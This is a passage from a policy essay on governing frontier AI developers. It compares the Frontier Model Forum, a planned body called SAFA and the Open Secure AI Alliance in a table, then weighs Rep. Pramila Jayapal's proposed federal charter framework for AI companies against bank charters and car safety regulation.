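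Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, sees technical standards as a way to protect human rights across borders. He argues that rights that depend on an executive's goodwill are only "discretions", which the executive can revoke. A standard written by SAFA's founders alone would have nearly the same weakness, since the founders could revoke it together.

A more neutral benchmark is the set of principles for international standards that a World Trade Organization committee agreed on in 2000. These include transparency, openness to the national bodies of all WTO members, impartiality, consensus and attention to developing countries. SAFA would have to change its reported plan considerably to meet them, but foreign regulators would then have a much better reason to use its tests.

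### Comparing three bodies

The table applies the seven questions to the situation in early December 2026. "Unknown" means no public answer was found, not that the answer is bad.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA as planned | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Member companies' representatives make up the board; voting rules unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Seats | Six large developers; none for the public on the board | Three founders; other members undecided | About 120 partners, mostly companies; public seats unknown |
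| Funding | Members' fees | Unknown; Hassabis's proposal relied mostly on industry | Unknown |
| Minutes | Invites comment on its jailbreak framework; minutes unknown | No published charter or draft rules | Invited comment on its incident-sharing draft; minutes unknown |
| Appeal | No published procedure | Unknown | Unknown, including for rejected applicants |
| Conflicts | Policy against lobbying; other rules unknown | Unknown | Linux Foundation is the host; rules for members unknown |
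| Results | No published measure of its effect on members | None yet | Public tools; no published measure of their effect |

The Frontier Model Forum does poorly on representation because only companies have seats on its board. This matters less while members can ignore its guidance, but it would become a serious problem if a legislature gave the Forum's briefs legal force.

The Open Secure AI Alliance has many more participants and a more neutral host. But most of its members sell or use AI products, and even a long list of companies can leave out the public. The missing voting rules also make it unclear whether Nvidia has one vote among 120 or considerably more influence.

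SAFA plans to do the most but has disclosed the least, which is understandable only until it launches. Outsiders will learn much more from its charter, budget and voting rules than from its chief executive's reputation. If the founders announce a famous chief executive and leave the voting rules for later, outsiders should treat SAFA as the founders' own project and its certificates as self-assessments.

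### The case for a public charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released a framework on 1 October for a National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies to get public permission to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the framework is not yet a bill. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Each charter would need renewal every ten years.

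The conditions answer several of the critics' complaints:

- High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release.
- Company boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
- Executives would certify compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.
- Inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.
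- Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both.
- States could adopt stricter protections.

Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, supports the framework and argues that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms. Voters could remove the legislators who set those terms, a check that no private body can offer. Charter fees would fund the authority, so much of its money would still come from companies, but they could not withhold it after a decision they disliked.

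The comparison with banks fits the small companies better than the large ones. Since the 1860s a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, has chartered national banks under general rules, so a bank does not need its own act of Congress. American legislatures once chartered corporations one at a time, and applicants lobbied and sometimes bribed them. States gradually replaced that system with general laws open to anyone who met the conditions. Jayapal's plan would bring back some of the old problem, because a company worth $5 billion could lose its right to operate after angering influential senators. Letting the authority charter every company under published criteria would avoid most of that problem.

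The framework also doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the ownership rule would apply to particular corporate structures. Google builds models, runs a cloud business and owns a search engine, so it would presumably have to split up. Open-weight developers could not meet the emergency shutdown rule, so the rule might stop American companies from releasing powerful open-weight models unless Congress made an exception. A public authority can therefore also write rules that exclude competitors, even unintentionally.

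Compulsory public rules need not go as far as charters. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator tests some of them and can force a recall. Sexton is therefore mistaken to list cars, alongside medicines and nuclear technology, as products that the United States vets before they reach the public. An AI law could treat closed models like cars, with public standards, company tests and a regulator that checks them. The regulator would need to check open-weight models before release.
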